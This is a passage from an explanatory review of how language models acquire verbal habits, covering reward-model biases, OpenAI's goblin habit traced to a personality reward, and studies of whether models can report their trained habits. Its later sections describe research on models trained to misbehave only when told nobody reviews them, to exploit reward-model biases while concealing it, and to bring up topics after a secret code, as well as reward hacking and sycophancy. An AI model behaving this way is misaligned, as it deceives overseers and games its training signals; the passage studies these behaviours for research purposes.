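The preferences for "love" and "freedom" came from the base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) retested the same ten reward models using 54 versions of the question and standard word lists from psychology. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love", higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever.

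The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, both before and after post-training. This suggests that the difference began in pretraining, before any rater was involved.

To test the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. The two still favoured different kinds of word. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Training on more data left a smaller gap, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. But in a further test, the same number of comparisons did not close the gap between Qwen models and either Llama or Gemma. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's training method was designed to preserve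 more of the base model.

This experiment is stronger evidence about causes than the Llama comparison is for "nuanced", because the researchers changed only the starting model. It shows that raters' choices don't fully determine which words a reward model favours. But it tested broad groups of value-laden words in small models, and nobody seems to have run the same test on "delve" or "intricate".

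The finding matters for word habits because the reward model and the policy often share a base model. If both initially favour "freedom", the reward model may reward the policy for using it. Their agreement would then make the habit look like good word choice.

Language models that judge responses directly may have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that when a model seems to prefer its own writing, it is favouring text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper's main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

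### Biases that remain in strong reward models

Reward models can also exaggerate patterns in the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them on pairs of responses and found that they chose the more structured response 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 per cent. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The study linked these biases to features of the training data that may have correlated with raters' choices without causing them.

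*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, four of them among the best available. One test came close to isolating the effect of a single phrase by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers to factual and mathematical questions. When the correct answer began this way, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without the phrase. Training on such scores would reward a policy for dropping the phrase even when it was guessing.

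Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias from inside the reward model. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers before it calculates the score. They separately averaged the lists for responses with and without the hedge, and took the difference between the two averages as the "direction" that represents hedging. They removed that direction from every response's list before the model calculated the score.

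This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. It also reduced length bias and, in some models, a preference for answers in a particular position in a list. Correcting these biases hardly affected the models' accuracy on a general benchmark, which went from 70.1 per cent to between 69.3 and 70.1 per cent.

Developers' own corrections can also introduce bias, as the length results show. The oldest of the five models favoured long answers, as early reward models often did. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised long answers instead and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Similarly, a developer who marks down "delve" could produce a reward model that penalises it even where it is the right word.

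Agreement with the user was harder to remove. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, the models scored the wrong answer higher between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement didn't solve the problem, because it also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

There is better evidence that raters are partly responsible for the bias towards flattery. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes work by Sharma and colleagues showing that responses that match a user's stated view often get higher ratings. A reward model that favours agreement may therefore be learning its data accurately. Flattery therefore differs from the penalty on "homosexuals", where the reward model seems to have generalised in a way the raters didn't intend.

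Fein and colleagues also class reward models' preference for particular language models' styles as resistant to their method, because the preference is entangled with the content of the responses. For 4,800 responses, they measured how typical each was of each of ten language models, relative to the other nine, and whether reward models scored more typical responses higher or lower. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in either direction, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

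If a reward model favours one language model's style, it may also reward the phrases that model often uses. The correlations don't prove this, since some models may write better answers, which a good reward model should score higher. Still, many developers train reward models on responses written by other language models, so a habit could in principle pass from one company's model to another's without any rater preferring it.

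### Odd symbols in stories

A recent experiment produced strange text without using any human ratings. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short stories. In their baseline version, a frozen copy of the same model scored each story against a fixed checklist, with items such as a coherent plot and believable characters, and that score was the reward.

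The scores rose steadily until they were close to the maximum. But the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps, as judged by a stronger model, GPT-5.2, which compared them with the untrained model's stories. The trained model's stories became more repetitive, and some contained non-English tokens. One story introduced a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for", followed by a short string of symbols where a length of time should have been, and then continued normally.

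Motwani and colleagues treat the symbols as reward hacking, which is plausible, but they don't report testing whether the symbols themselves raised the score. The symbols may have had no effect on the score and could have spread by chance or as a side effect of other changes. Scoring two versions of the same story, one with the symbols and one with "twenty years" in their place, would help decide between these explanations.

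Their own method had the judge compare stories with one another and added an item to the checklist every 100 steps. It produced less repetition than either the baseline or the untrained model, and human readers preferred its stories to the untrained model's 70.5 per cent of the time. The same judge could therefore produce better or worse habits depending on how the researchers turned its judgments into rewards. Human taste could have influenced the baseline only through whatever the judge had learned in earlier training.

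### What researchers have measured in current models

Most of the word counts come from older models, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* found few comparable measurements of verbal habits for the models that eight developers were offering on October 1, 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The developers had published some related figures. Anthropic's automated audit gave Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. But a model can flatter users in different words each time, or repeat a stock phrase while correcting them, so this score is weak evidence about vocabulary. Xiaomi counted how often its model repeated identical requests to software tools, which measures repeated actions rather than wording. OpenAI showed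 selected examples of clearer writing but gave no rate for any phrase.

The rest of the evidence on current models came mainly from users' posts and reviews. Some people found GPT-6 Astra's prose dense, while others praised Opus 5.5 for sounding less formulaic. These reports can help identify phrases to count, but they rarely include the full prompts and responses, and people are more likely to write about a phrase if it annoys them.

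The review proposes measuring the share of responses that contain a given expression and the share in which human judges find it unnecessary or inappropriate. If "nuanced" appeared in 8 per cent of a model's responses and judges objected to it in 6 per cent, most of its uses would be out of place. Researchers would need to record the exact version of the model, because companies sometimes replace a model without changing its name, and keep separate lists for each language.

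These measures would show which habits a model has, but not which grader, if any, had rewarded them. To find that out, someone has to score responses with the grader the developer used in training, and outsiders can do that only if the developer releases it. OpenAI had both its models' responses and the reward signals behind them when it looked for the source of the goblin habit.

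## How did OpenAI's models come to talk about goblins?

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and some users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI responded by checking for verbal tics. It included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of them and asked for a count. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. Both words may still have been rare, since OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates and an increase from four responses in 100,000 to eleven would also be a rise of 175 per cent.

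The habit was obvious in GPT-5.4, which followed in March 2026. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a post by the user pants2 titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* described a chat with three mentions of goblins in four messages, including "legal goblins" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins". The user estimated that the word came up in more than half of all conversations. OpenAI's employees had also noticed, and the company began a second investigation.

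### The link to the Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which adds instructions to their conversations. The instructions for "Nerdy" called for a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts that OpenAI published don't mention goblins. Yet Nerdy accounted for 66.7 per cent of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, though it produced only 2.5 per cent of all responses.

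Nerdy accounted for 66.7% of the goblins but only 2.5% of responses, while everything else accounted for 33.3% of the goblins and 97.5% of responses. A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as a response without it (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). If no response had more than one goblin, then at most about one in 78 of the other responses had one, even if every Nerdy response did. People who saw goblins in half their conversations were probably having long or playful ones, or had chosen Nerdy themselves.

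OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread the word "goblin" more evenly across ChatGPT, but a trend could also produce uneven use. If people online say "goblin" mostly when they are joking, a model that learned from them will say it mostly when someone asks for jokes, even without a reward. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games, which could make goblins come up more often in its replies.

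The growth in goblins under each personality is better evidence that training was involved. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces part of a chart in which OpenAI compared GPT-5.2, from December 2025, with GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | GPT-5.4's rate as a multiple of GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
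| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | slight fall | below 1 |

If the Nerdy instructions stayed the same between the two models, they can't explain a fortyfold increase by themselves. OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches models to follow personality instructions.

### What the audit compared

To test this, OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to go through responses that its models had written during reinforcement learning. The audit compared how each reward signal had scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with how it had scored responses to the same task that contained neither. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. OpenAI reports that this signal showed "positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets", meaning that in about three-quarters of the sets of tasks, responses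 containing either word tended to score higher.

The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which goblin responses scored higher. It is not the share of individual comparisons they won or the size of their advantage, though retellings often get this wrong. The Deep Feed (2026), for example, says that the reward scored creature words "76.2% more favorably", while Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the figure correctly. Each dataset counts once, so one in which goblin responses scored a hundredth of a point higher counts as much as one in which they scored a whole point higher. The earlier arithmetic on bonuses and penalties shows how much depends on the size of the advantage.

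OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were equally likely to favour the creatures or not, at least 16 of 21 would favour them about once in 75 audits. Choosing the most striking of many reward signals makes a chance result more likely, but OpenAI had suspected personality training before the audit, so chance is not the best explanation.

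A more serious problem is that this reward was meant to favor playful answers, which are also the most likely to mention goblins. Answers that mentioned goblins could therefore have scored higher in most datasets even if the reward gave no credit for the word itself.

Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* says that the reward favoured creature responses over "otherwise similar answers", which obscures this problem. OpenAI compared responses to the same task, which is a much looser match. OpenAI's post also says that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures". That may be true, but OpenAI reported no minimal-pair test that would confirm it.

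### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared in other responses. To find out why, it tracked the rate of mentions during training with and without those instructions. According to OpenAI, the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1 to 5 per cent of Nerdy samples, they might have risen from 0.02 to 0.1 per cent of the other samples.

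This is fairly good evidence that the habit transferred, because the samples without the instructions earned no Nerdy reward and changed in step with those that did. However, some other reward in the same training could have encouraged mentions of goblins in both sets of samples. An ablation, which here means repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, could test this. If goblins still became more common, that reward would not be the whole cause. OpenAI published no ablation, and one on a full-sized model would be expensive, but a smaller model might have been enough.

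The figures for released models also don't fit well with equal growth. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew about 40-fold under Nerdy and 1.6-fold under the default personality, so the ratio between the two grew by a factor of about 24. Equal growth would have left it unchanged. The two comparisons may not conflict, since one covers training samples and the other covers users' conversations with two finished models. Later training could have reduced goblins in ordinary answers, or the training samples without the Nerdy instructions could have included many other playful prompts. Some of the habit clearly spread to other settings, but it spread very unevenly in the released models, with the largest increases in the livelier personalities.

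OpenAI proposes that the habit can also spread through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example answers. Developers often take some of these examples from earlier models' responses. Once reinforcement learning has made playful answers with goblins more common, some of them end up among the next model's examples. That model is then more likely to write "goblin" even before a grader scores its answers.

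Suppose, for illustration, that each round of reinforcement learning triples the odds of the word "goblin", which starts in 0.1 per cent of responses. If every new model began from that same starting point, each would end at about 0.3 per cent. If each new model instead learned to imitate the previous model's responses, the word would reach about 2.6 per cent after three rounds. Imitation alone would keep the rate the same, so the growth comes from the reward, or from developers selecting responses that happen to mention goblins more often than average.

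Reuse can also spread a word beyond its original setting. If an answer came from the Nerdy personality but went into the training data without the Nerdy instructions, the next model would learn to give that answer to an ordinary question. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

It does say that GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained "many datapoints" with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. That is consistent with the feedback loop but doesn't establish it. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici asks what share of the data came from models. The explanation depends on that share, because goblins in stories that people wrote for the training set would not be part of any loop.

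### Removing the reward, the data and the word

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's responses fell sharply. The drop is weak evidence that the model itself had changed, because two-thirds of the mentions had come from Nerdy. Moving those users to settings with the ordinary rate would cut the total by about 66 per cent even if the model's weights stayed the same.

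The company also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. Removing the reward stops further reinforcement, but it doesn't undo what a model has already learned, and it leaves old responses in the data for the next model to imitate. Filtering catches those responses only if they contain words someone thought to look for, and a crude filter would also remove sensible answers about raccoons. Bogdanovici points out that a reward for personality could equally have encouraged certain sentence structures or kinds of joke, which a word search would miss.

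Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. This is the clearest sign in OpenAI's published material that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

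After employees noticed the goblins while testing Codex, OpenAI banned them in its instructions. Willison (2026) published the wording on 28 April. It prohibits mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other animal or creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive to "never talk about goblins"* (2026) reported that the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. The instructions for earlier models do not contain it.

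An instruction of this kind takes effect at once and takes little effort to add, but it doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free". The ban never applied to people who reached the model another way, such as through Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different models. According to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena posted a chart of creature words in successive GPT models and said that it gave GPT-5.5 no instruction against gremlins. The chart supported users' reports before OpenAI had explained anything.

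A developer who wants to keep a playful reward but lose the goblins needs a more selective correction. To test one, the June 2026 study *Anatomy of Post-Training* planted several unwanted traits in preference data, including overconfidence, relentless cheerfulness and a "goblin weave", and then tried to adjust the reward so that training would not pass them on. The goblin weave called for three to six goblins per answer as metaphors for problems, in otherwise "clean professional English". This design separates the word from the playful style, which OpenAI's audit could not do.

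### Earlier goblins and other explanations

OpenAI's models mentioned gremlins and goblins before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's linguistics blog post *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a search of old chats. In those chats, "gremlin" first appeared on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" on 27 March 2025. Both came up often that spring. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit "may have started earlier" than November 2025 and links to a Reddit thread.

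Ace Linguist had taken the gremlins for a deliberate attempt to sound young. The blog traces them to Tumblr, a social network whose users have long called themselves gremlins and goblins, and notes that OpenAI reportedly made deals for data from both Tumblr and Reddit in 2024. It says it is unclear whether the data arrived in time to affect these models. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but they do show that some of the creature words appeared roughly a year before the model in which OpenAI first measured a rise. The models were therefore already using words that a reward could strengthen.

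Text from the web could explain why the model ever called a fault a goblin, and the reward could explain why it later did so much more often. Bogdanovici takes roughly this view, that the vocabulary came from internet culture and the reward amplified it. Engineering slang is another likely source. "Gremlin" began as Royal Air Force slang for unexplained faults in aircraft, and programmers still use it for bugs. A commenter replying to pants2 suggested that models use such metaphors because they pack a lot of meaning into one word. That would help explain "memory gremlin", but it is a weaker explanation for a fortyfold increase between two models released three months apart.

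Other guesses circulated in the days before OpenAI published its account. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, suspected that "a couple of the RLHF raters must have been really into it" and that training had exaggerated their taste. A reader later declared Alexander right based on OpenAI's post. The post supports the idea that training exaggerated a preference, but it doesn't attribute the Nerdy reward to human raters. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, also told Northeastern Global News that the goblins probably came from human feedback, which OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied. Another Hacker News user wondered whether the word was a watermark, a hidden sign that a text came from ChatGPT. That is very unlikely, because OpenAI tried to get rid of the word.

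*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also tried to reproduce the habit directly and mostly failed. It asked five GPT models short questions, ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. *Goblin Mode* took this as evidence against the habit coming from training on feedback, and leaned towards the explanation that programming tasks sometimes bring out a state in which the models talk about goblins.

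The test was poorly suited to detecting the habit. Users had complained about goblins as metaphors for problems, and a model asked to name an animal has no problem to describe. Ten responses are also very few, since a word that appears in 2 per cent of responses has an 82 per cent chance of appearing in none of the ten. A model's choice of a favourite word also seems to be a poor guide to the words it uses when explaining something. In the oddest result, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten as its favourite word beginning with G and ending with N, while GPT-5.5 never did, although OpenAI found far more goblins in the later models' ordinary answers.

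Half of these tests used the full Codex instructions, including the ban on creatures. GPT-5.5 called goblins "good" in all ten answers with the instructions and "bad" in all ten without them. The ban may not have caused the difference, because it is a small part of a long prompt, but the result shows that instructions can change answers in ways their writers didn't plan.

### What OpenAI did not publish

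Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how strong the reward for goblins was, because the post gives no absolute rates or average difference in score. It also doesn't explain what produced the Nerdy score. Bogdanovici's list of possibilities includes a reward model, a language model acting as judge, and human preferences. These would need different fixes. A judge that favored whimsical metaphors might need only better instructions, while a reward model that had learned the same preference from its training data would probably need retraining.

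Bogdanovici also notes that the post doesn't return to users' original complaint that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. The goblins were one symptom that OpenAI happened to count. The post doesn't report whether compliments or chumminess increased over the same period, or whether the repairs reduced them. Both would be harder to count than goblins and would matter more to many users.

OpenAI's chart covers its "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, but not its "Instant" models, which reply straight away. The chart therefore can't show whether the Instant models had the habit too, and Bogdanovici again infers too much in concluding that it probably arose in the training of the Thinking models.

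The largest gap is whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so it can't be used to test these repairs. Later models could be, but OpenAI does not seem to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or their successors. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* no longer listed the Nerdy personality. Its example of the Friendly personality, an answer about teaching a raccoon to play tennis, promised the user "a fuzzy chaos gremlin", though OpenAI may have written or generated that example before the repairs. In about August, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reported a new habit, swearing.

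## Can a model report the word habits it has been given?

OpenAI discovered its models' habit of mentioning goblins by counting the mentions. Asking the models would have been easier and might also have revealed habits that nobody had thought to count, but *Goblin Mode*'s favourite-word test had already suggested that a model's answers may be a poor guide to its habits.

Researchers usually study this by giving a model a known habit and then asking the model about it. They train it with examples or rewards but, as in Greenspoon's experiment, never state the rule.

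### Recipes without butter

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitation. The original model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, Agarwal replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute, such as olive oil for butter, and the model then trained on the corrected recipes. Another version learned by reinforcement, with a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients missing from its recipe. Agarwal then asked all the versions four questions about each of 100 new dishes:

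| What Agarwal measured | Original model | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which the model would use none of the five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Dishes for which it said a professional chef would use at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients it listed as ones it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Answers naming at least one, when the question said it had been trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

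Training by reward and training by imitation both taught the model to avoid the ingredients, and both made it worse at listing them. Agarwal had expected the reward to preserve more of this ability than imitation, but it preserved less. This is probably because the reward depended only on whether certain words appeared, so the model learned to suppress those words in any context, whereas the imitated recipes also contained a good deal of ordinary cooking knowledge. A model that can hardly write "butter" will have trouble saying that chefs use butter, or that it avoids butter.

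Agarwal also tried rewarding the model for leaving out the five ingredients when it described its own cooking and including them when it described a chef's. The model did not learn the distinction and included them almost everywhere. It left all five out of its own ingredient lists for only about 3 per cent of dishes.

The original model had no constraint to report, so its score of 0.48 came from guesses or from ordinary remarks about cooking, and the fall to 0.16 does not show a loss of knowledge about a constraint. When the question included the false premise that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, the original model named at least one of the five in 65 per cent of its answers, since butter and sugar are easy guesses. The trained models therefore did worse than a model that was guessing. A top score of five was also unrealistic, because the question was about ingredients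 that a traditional chef would use, and few dishes contain all five.

Adding twenty examples (about 2 per cent of the training data) in which the model named all five ingredients left the score at 0.16. The same examples raised the figure in the last row from 19 to 43 per cent, so the result depends a good deal on how the question is worded.

Agarwal then looked for the constraint inside the model with *probes*, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers. The probes predicted which of the five ingredients the model would leave out before it began a recipe. The best probe was right 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Some of that 6.4-point difference may come from recognising the cuisine, since a Scandinavian salmon dish rarely contains soy sauce. The model's own answers about what it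 would use predicted its recipes better than any probe, at 87.8 per cent. Agarwal concludes that the model could use the information and failed only when it had to list what it avoided.

The probing figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Garlic was missing from only 19 per cent of the recipes used for probing, yet the trained models left out all five ingredients in about 94 per cent or more of ordinary recipes. The probed recipes seem to have come from a model that had not learned the ban. If so, they reveal little about knowledge of the ban. Asking a model which ingredients it would use is also close to asking it to write the recipe again.

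The study was small, with one model, five ingredients and one wording for each question. Reporting that a word is avoided also differs from reporting that one is overused, because an accurate report of avoidance has to contain the word that training has suppressed. A model that overuses "goblin", by contrast, might say it when someone asks about its habits, and so appear to know about a habit that it was only repeating.

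### Habits that models described correctly

Betley and colleagues reported much better results in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, and then asked the models about themselves. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Interpretability* that the models could describe such tendencies fairly accurately, although the examples never named them.

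One of Betley's tasks, a game called Make Me Say, was close to a word habit. The model learned to steer a conversation until the other person said a secret word, without saying the word itself. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with open models. After the more extensive of their two kinds of training, they classed 72 per cent of the answers as self-aware when the secret word was "ring" and 68 per cent when it was "spring", compared with 100 per cent for risky choices. Since the model had learned not to say the secret word, it can't have answered correctly simply by repeating its habit.

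Some of the questions were easy to guess correctly, though. One asked whether the model preferred risk or safety, and another asked which of ten words, including "ring", the model wanted the user to say. Bozoukov and colleagues don't show how the original models answered, so it is unclear how much of the success came from training.

The researchers also found that adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the trained models' self-descriptions. This suggests that some of these descriptions arise because training pushes the model towards everything it associates with risk, making both risky choices and the word "risky" more likely. The model could then describe itself correctly without examining its own choices. This would work less well for a habit with no common name.

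Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each shopping for a different kind of thing, and randomly decided how much each one cared about five features, so nobody could have guessed their preferences. For example, Macbeth was looking for a flat and was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing as that character.

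The weights that the models reported had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini with the weights implied by their choices. When the original models answered the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge can't explain the result. Training the models to report correctly on half of the characters raised the correlation for the others to about 0.75. The results are good evidence that a model trained only on choices can state the rule behind them. But the models may have learned what Macbeth likes as they would learn a fact about anyone else, rather than by observing their own behaviour.

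### Explaining an invented word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B. They adjusted only the numbers representing that word until using it to describe the desired answer produced, for example, flattery. They then asked Gemma to explain the word instead of itself.

The researchers tested each explanation by putting it in the request in place of the invented word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. The explanation for flattery made Gemma's answers as flattering as the training examples. Across seven invented words, explanations closed an average of 83 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples.

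The only word habit among the seven did worst. Hewitt and colleagues had trained an invented word to make Gemma overuse "like". "Like" made up 9 per cent of the words in the training examples and 0.3 per cent of those in Gemma's usual answers. The invented word reproduced the habit completely, but the explanation closed only 32 per cent of the gap between those rates. Even that figure may overstate what Gemma could explain, because a second model wrote the final explanation from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it detected how often those answers contained "like".

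When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of this invented word, it gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect. The new word had started with the same numbers as "single", so the synonyms seem to reflect that starting point rather than the word's later effect.

Gemma also gave "lack" as a synonym for an invented word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from about 43 sentences to 16, and also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An interviewer who expected "short" would have marked "lack" as wrong, just as Greenspoon's interview would have missed a speaker who was deliberately listing jewels.

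### Is the model describing itself?

A model can also give a correct answer without knowing its own habits. People have written so much about chatbots and "delve" that any recent model could guess it overuses the word, whether or not it does. The goblins have had a lot of press coverage too. An auditor should therefore ask the same question of unrelated models and of the version of the model from before the training.

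Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made comparisons of this kind using nine behavioural tests and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The tests covered behaviours such as social bias, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a task. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated how well its predictions matched its behaviour:

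| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model and questions, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

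Seeing the test questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. A model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of the models' own past behaviour, an outside model with the same records made better predictions.

The models could have failed to predict their own behaviour because little of it was specific to them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test was specific to a model. The share was only about 4 per cent for a test of knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, but it reached about 97 per cent in tests of whether agents followed a company's policies. They also excluded cases where the measurements were too noisy, or the behaviour too constant, to predict. Models' predictions about themselves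 did add a little information beyond what could be inferred from other models' behaviour, so the evidence does not rule out all self-knowledge.

Asking the model about itself ("you") instead of AI agents in general lowered the predicted rate of harmful behaviour by an average of 15 percentage points. The answers to both versions predicted about equally well which situations were worse, so an auditor may lose nothing by asking about AI agents in general.

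None of these tests concerned vocabulary. The models also had not recently been trained on the behaviours in question, which may be why the results are much worse than those of Plunkett and colleagues, who trained their models on 50 examples of each character's choices. An accidental word habit is probably closer to Blandfort and Pawar's case, because it concerns how often a word appears across many kinds of conversation and may never appear in training as a distinct pattern.

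In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar problem in experiments on whether models can report their internal states. In one experiment, a model learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well, so the model's success didn't show that it was reading its own activity.

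### Better questions and trained reports

Levin's longer interview found many more aware people than the short one did. Asking models more questions has helped much less. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. They asked each model what topic it had been trained on, and a second model used the answer to guess the topic. These guesses averaged 1.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 for guesses based on answers to twenty ordinary questions.

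Indirect questions can also fail. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, and five matching controls that did not learn to misbehave. They tried supplying the first words of an answer and asking the model to play a character other than an assistant, but both methods produced the bad behaviour as often in the controls as in the models that had learned it. Supplying the first words has worked in some other experiments, but according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), success depends heavily on the exact words.

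Training models to report their habits has worked much better. Goel and colleagues trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 models whose hidden topics they knew. When they added it to 100 new models and asked each about its hidden topic, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5. But the adapter was almost useless for questions about news stories that a model had learned.

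In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their adapter on a wider range of behaviours, using a model that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this. The model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never reported the objective behind them, which was to get high scores from reward models.

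Adapters can also make models report behaviours they do not have. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested Shenoy's adapter on seven models with known hidden behaviours and one without any. The share of answers that revealed the right behaviour ranged from none to all, depending on the model. Where none did, almost every answer described a behaviour the model did not have.

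Kutsyk and Zieliński then trained a separate adapter for each model on the data that had taught the model its behaviour. With the adapters, all seven models gave at least some correct reports, and the share of answers describing invented behaviours fell from 59 to 29 per cent. But the test was generous, because it counted a question as a success if any one of five answers was right. The training also used leading prompts, including answers that began "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that". Such training may suggest the answer even more strongly than the long interviews Thaver distrusted.

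Researchers can run some checks on models that psychologists couldn't run on people. DeNike had to interrupt speakers to find out when they became aware, but Kutsyk and Zieliński could question copies of a model saved at five points as it learned to answer in French after a secret code. The model rarely reported the habit correctly until it had largely learned it, and then did so for more than half of the questions. Researchers can also put each question to a fresh copy, so one question can't suggest the answer to the next.

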